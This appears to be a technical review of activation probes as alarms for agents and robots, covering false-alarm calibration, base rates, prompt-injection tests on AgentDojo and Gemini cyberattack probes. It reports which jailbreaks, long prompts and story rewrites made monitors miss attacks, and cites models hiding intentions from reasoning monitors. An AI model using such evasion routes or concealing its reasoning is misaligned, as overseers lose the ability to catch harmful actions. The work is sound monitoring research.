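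A robot arm above a table can usually stop safely too, and 3.5 seconds is more than enough for an automatic stop. Human gaze typically precedes a reach by about half a second, and even that could be enough for a fast controller. Half a second would be too short for a person who had to notice the alarm, look at the scene and take over. Stopping the arm first would give that person more time, but a robot pouring coffee beans may spill them if it stops halfway. A car at speed can't pause while somebody decides, so it needs a much earlier warning.

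## What would make a readout usable as an alarm?

Even a timely warning is of little use if it also sounds in most harmless episodes. An alarm is a rule for acting on the score a readout produces, for example by pausing a robot arm, holding a message or calling a person. The rule needs a threshold, a way to combine repeated readings, and a reliable estimate of how often it will be wrong. Gao checked these requirements in four tests of monitors for language models and agents, and none of the monitors qualified as a valid alarm.

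### What a claim about an alarm has to fix

Gao argues that a claim about a monitor is incomplete until the researcher has fixed eight things. The table shows the eight choices for the main test. The test used AgentDojo, the benchmark of multi-step tasks on which Attention Tracker was close to chance. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool output containing a hidden instruction, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out.

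| What to fix | The question it answers | The choice for AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What does the monitor predict? | Whether the agent carries out the hidden instruction |
| Observability | What can a predictor without activations see? | The full visible history, including the tool output |
| Identity | Which cases are too alike to be in both training and test data? | Cases with the same user task |
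| Timing | When does the monitor read the activations? | At the agent's first step after the tool output |
| Unit | Per what does one count false alarms? | Per case, with ten attempts at each case |
| Comparator | What does the probe have to beat? | Word statistics, task details and forecasts by a larger model |
| Calibration | Which data set the threshold? | Separate cases, 100 of which included a harmless attempt |
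| Cost | What do the monitor and its mistakes cost? | Measured only in part |

Changing one of these choices can change the result substantially. With ten attempts per case and a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, the predictor without activations detected 5% of the cases in which the agent obeyed the hidden instruction. With one attempt per case, it detected 36%, although there were only 14 such cases.

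The evidence can support one of three claims, each requiring more than the last. Good ranking on new cases establishes only *representation accessibility*. To show *restricted predictive value*, the readout must also improve on a strong predictor that doesn't use activations. *Alarm-policy validity* further requires a threshold set on separate data, a false-alarm rate that stays within its limit on new cases, and enough test cases to measure a useful detection rate.

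The table compares predictors with and without activations in the four tests. It reports detection at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. The refusal figures cover only the 762 requests not in the training data.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC without | AUROC with | Detected without | Detected with | Highest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user's input is high-stakes | 0.94 | 0.96 | 38% | 64% | Restricted predictive value |
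| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.91 | 0.94 | 62% | 71% | Restricted predictive value |
| Whether an agent obeys a hidden instruction (AgentDojo) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 5% | 3% | Representation accessibility |
| Whether a browser agent will fail (ST-WebAgentBench) | 0.85 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | Representation accessibility |

Activations clearly helped in the first two tests, where small gains in AUROC came with much larger gains in detection. Gao required a valid alarm to detect at least 80% of cases, but that threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Someone guarding against a disaster might find an alarm that catches 64% useful.

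### How a high AUROC can go with no detections

One AgentDojo probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt and had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts. But at the 5% setting, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the hidden instruction at least once.

A readout can have a high AUROC and still make a poor alarm. In an invented example, all 100 harmful cases score 0.8, while 92 of 100 harmless cases score 0.5 and the other 8 score 0.95. A harmful case outranks a harmless one in 92% of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold low enough to catch the harmful cases also gives false alarms in at least 8% of harmless cases, so an alarm limited to a lower rate would miss every harmful case. The AUROC weights all pairs equally, whereas the performance of an alarm with a strict limit on false alarms depends mostly on the few highest-scoring harmless cases.

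Choosing between probes by AUROC can therefore favour the wrong one. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor specifically for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

### False alarms add up over a task

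An agent may make many calls in one task, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless call has a probability p of setting off the alarm and the calls are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each call has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 23% for five calls, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-call task, the false-alarm rate per call would have to be about 0.5%.

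Calls in the same task are rarely independent, so the formula gives only a rough idea. If the same harmless feature set off the alarm on all ten calls or on none, the rate per task would stay at 5%. If no task had more than one false alarm, it would be 50%. An operator therefore can't work out from the rate per call how many tasks the alarm will interrupt, and the researcher has to measure that directly. Raghav's probe, for example, flagged few calls in the episodes where the agent held out, but at least one call in most of those episodes.

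The problem is greater for robots because they produce readings continuously. A policy that gives new activations every 0.4 seconds produces 50 readings in a 20-second episode. If each reading had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, false alarms would interrupt 92% of harmless episodes. Successive readings of the same scene are similar, so the true figure would be lower, but a 5% false-alarm rate per reading is clearly too high.

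### How many harmless cases does a threshold need?

A researcher who wants at most 5% false alarms might set the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. The true false-alarm rate will exceed 5% only if none of those cases came from the highest-scoring 5% of harmless cases in general. If the cases are independent, the probability of that is 0.95ᵐ. It is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so the researcher needs at least 59 to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. The general formula is

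m ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − α)

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate.

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Meeting these minimums doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of harmful cases. With more harmless cases, the researcher can lower the threshold a little. Gao had 100 harmless cases for AgentDojo, enough to set the threshold at the second-highest score for the 5% limit and the fifth-highest for the 10% limit.

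The cases also have to be independent, so a hundred readings from one task don't count as a hundred cases. In the test on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of browser tasks, the agent took thousands of steps, but the data for setting the threshold covered only 23 harmless task templates. That is too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and the alarm never sounded. It would be misleading to report this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

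Even with enough cases, the limit on false alarms holds only if new cases resemble the ones that set the threshold. This condition did not hold on AgentDojo. At the threshold meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate, the main probe, which read only the last token of the prompt, raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). The predictor that used no activations raised 15 (20.0%), both alone and combined with the probe. If the test cases had resembled the earlier ones, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Both sets of cases came from the same benchmark and agent, and differed only in the tasks users requested.

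An average false-alarm rate can also hide a higher rate on some tasks. At the 5% setting, both false alarms from the predictor without activations came from tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

These results come from one small model, one attack and one layer, and AgentDojo had two fewer harmful cases than Gao planned for. The results are good evidence that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a working alarm, but they don't show how often alarms fail.

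### When harmful actions are rare

Most test sets contain many harmful cases. In ordinary use they may be very rare, and then nearly all alarms are false. If a share p of calls is harmful, the alarm detects a share d of those and flags a share f of harmless calls, the share of alarms that are correct is

pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one call in 10,000 is harmful. An alarm with about the same rates as Raghav's probe detects 82% of harmful calls and flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million calls, 100 are harmful and the alarm catches 82 of them. It also flags 49,995 harmless calls, so only one alarm in 611 is right.

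For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 12,000 calls. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence would take about 36,500 independent harmless cases, far more than any robot study described so far collected.

Whether one correct alarm in 611 is acceptable depends on what happens when the alarm sounds. If a check costs one dollar and always prevents the harm, it pays for itself when the harm would cost more than $611. An automatic check could easily be worth running before an agent sends money or deletes a database, but it wouldn't be worth calling a person 50,000 times to catch 82 minor errors.

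Many systems therefore run a lightweight alarm on every case and a more resource-intensive check only on the cases it flags. In the example above, suppose a second monitor reads only the flagged calls and keeps 80% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. About 66 harmful and 1,000 harmless calls remain, so one in 16 is harmful. This estimate is optimistic, because the second monitor may well repeat the first one's mistakes on harmless calls.

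Stopping an agent can also do damage. Gao cites a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 that could lower an agent's success rate when the system acted on its warnings. Measuring the benefit of intervening requires a separate test that compares episodes in which the system acts on the alarm with episodes in which it doesn't.

### Why read the activations at all?

An ideal monitor with the agent's full input O could do anything a probe does. If the activations are A = f(O), any rule h(A) can be rewritten as h(f(O)), which uses only the input.

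But f is the agent's own network up to the layer that the probe reads, and a text monitor would have to learn or imitate the relevant part of that computation. In the chess experiments, for example, the board position fully determined Leela's activations, but a linear probe could read later moves well only from the trained network, which had already performed computations that a linear probe can't.

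Probes also need very little extra computation, because the agent computes the activations anyway. In Gao's measurements, saving one layer's activations added no detectable delay to single requests and 0.067% to batches of eight. The comparison predictor for AgentDojo needed three forecasts from a model twice the size of the agent. A probe that only matches such a predictor may still be the better choice, though Gao did not compare them using equal amounts of computation.

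A text classifier can also need little computing. Raghav trained one on the same examples as the probe, and it did almost as well. A practical comparison would measure how much each monitor detects with the same number of labelled examples and the same amount of computing.

The outcome may also be partly undecided when the monitor takes its reading, as it may have been in Raghav's early rounds. In 31 of the 82 AgentDojo test cases, the agent obeyed the hidden instruction on some attempts and not on others.

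### How probes for Gemini coped with new inputs

The most detailed evidence on transfer comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes classify the user's request and don't predict the model's next action, but the same difficulty arises when inputs change.

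The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns, then tested them on new data that included prompts of up to about a million tokens. They also applied known *jailbreaks*, which disguise a request so that a model or its monitor lets it through. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed and its false alarms on long prompts from ordinary coding traffic.

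| Detector | Short attacks | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
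| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe failed almost completely on long prompts. Suppose an attack takes up 1,000 tokens that score 10 each, and all other tokens score −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 2,000 tokens, so the probe detects the attack, but it falls to −0.99 in a prompt of a million tokens, and the probe misses it.

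Taking the highest running average solves this problem but gives a long, harmless prompt many more chances to score high somewhere. The probe that did this flagged 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but it still diluted the attack over a long prompt. Applying the learned weights within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest-scoring window worked.

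Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither remedy did much to improve detection of multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included some. The windowed probe missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Kramár and colleagues then used the probe's result for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Google has since deployed probes of this kind with Gemini.

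### Probes as one safeguard among several

Companies that use activation monitors tend to combine them with other checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's own agents that starts with activation probes, then uses a model that reviews activity, two stages of automated investigation and finally people.

Some newer tools produce a description instead of a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description such as "about to delete the file" would need the same tests as a probe's score before anyone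 used it as an alarm.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey explains that the company wants them because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which may make monitors that read only text less effective.

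Training an agent against a monitor can weaken the monitor's signal. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing models for bad intentions in their written reasoning led them to hide those intentions.

In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues that a monitor built on features defined in words can never be completely sound, because the network's computation need not match those words. He recommends limits that hold whatever the monitor reports. One is *taint tracking*, in which the surrounding software marks all data that came from the model and keeps it away from protected parts of the system. This could stop an agent from changing a password file even if every probe missed the attempt.

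### A test protocol for a next-target alarm

Suppose an alarm should stop a robot arm that is about to grasp something other than the instructed object. The readout gives each object a probability of being the next target, and the alarm score is the sum of the probabilities for all objects except the instructed one. If the arm is instructed to grasp the mug and the readout gives the mug 0.2, the bowl 0.7 and the plate 0.1, the score is 0.8 and the predicted target is the bowl.

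1. Label each episode with the object on which the gripper first closes, whatever the instruction was. Give episodes in which it closes on nothing a label of their own, and keep the failed grasps.

2. Include conflict tests, with objects moved and unusual objects requested, and keep each scene in only one of the training, threshold and test sets. Collect at least 100 wrong grasps for the final test. If the alarm catches 80 of them, the 95% margin is about ±8 percentage points.

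3. Train a comparison predictor on the same episodes, using the camera images, the instruction and the arm's motion up to the same moment. Also score the simple guesses, such as the scene's usual object and the object nearest the gripper. If the readout does no better than these, its only possible advantage is cost.

4. Set the threshold on separate episodes in which the arm took the right object, using the highest score in each episode before the gripper closed. A limit of 5% per episode needs at least 59 such episodes from independently varied scenes. They should include changed scenes, because otherwise the alarm may simply respond to anything unfamiliar. This takes patience with a policy like π0.5, which reached the moved object in only 21% of episodes, so that 59 correct grasps would take about 280 attempts. Leave the threshold unchanged after this step.

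5. Choose the lead time before the test, allowing for the interval between readings and the time the arm needs to stop. Count an alarm as a detection only if it comes at least that early. A result might then read: "The alarm caught 70% of wrong grasps at least one second before the gripper closed, with false alarms in 4% of correct episodes. The comparison predictor caught 45% at the same limit." Report separately how often the alarm named the object that the arm was going for.

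6. Repeat the threshold and detection tests whenever the policy, the cameras or the set of objects changes. Retraining can alter the activations even when the arm seems to behave as before, and a probe trained on the old network may then give meaningless scores. Until there are enough new episodes to certify a threshold, the operator should treat the alarm as switched off and rely on another safeguard.
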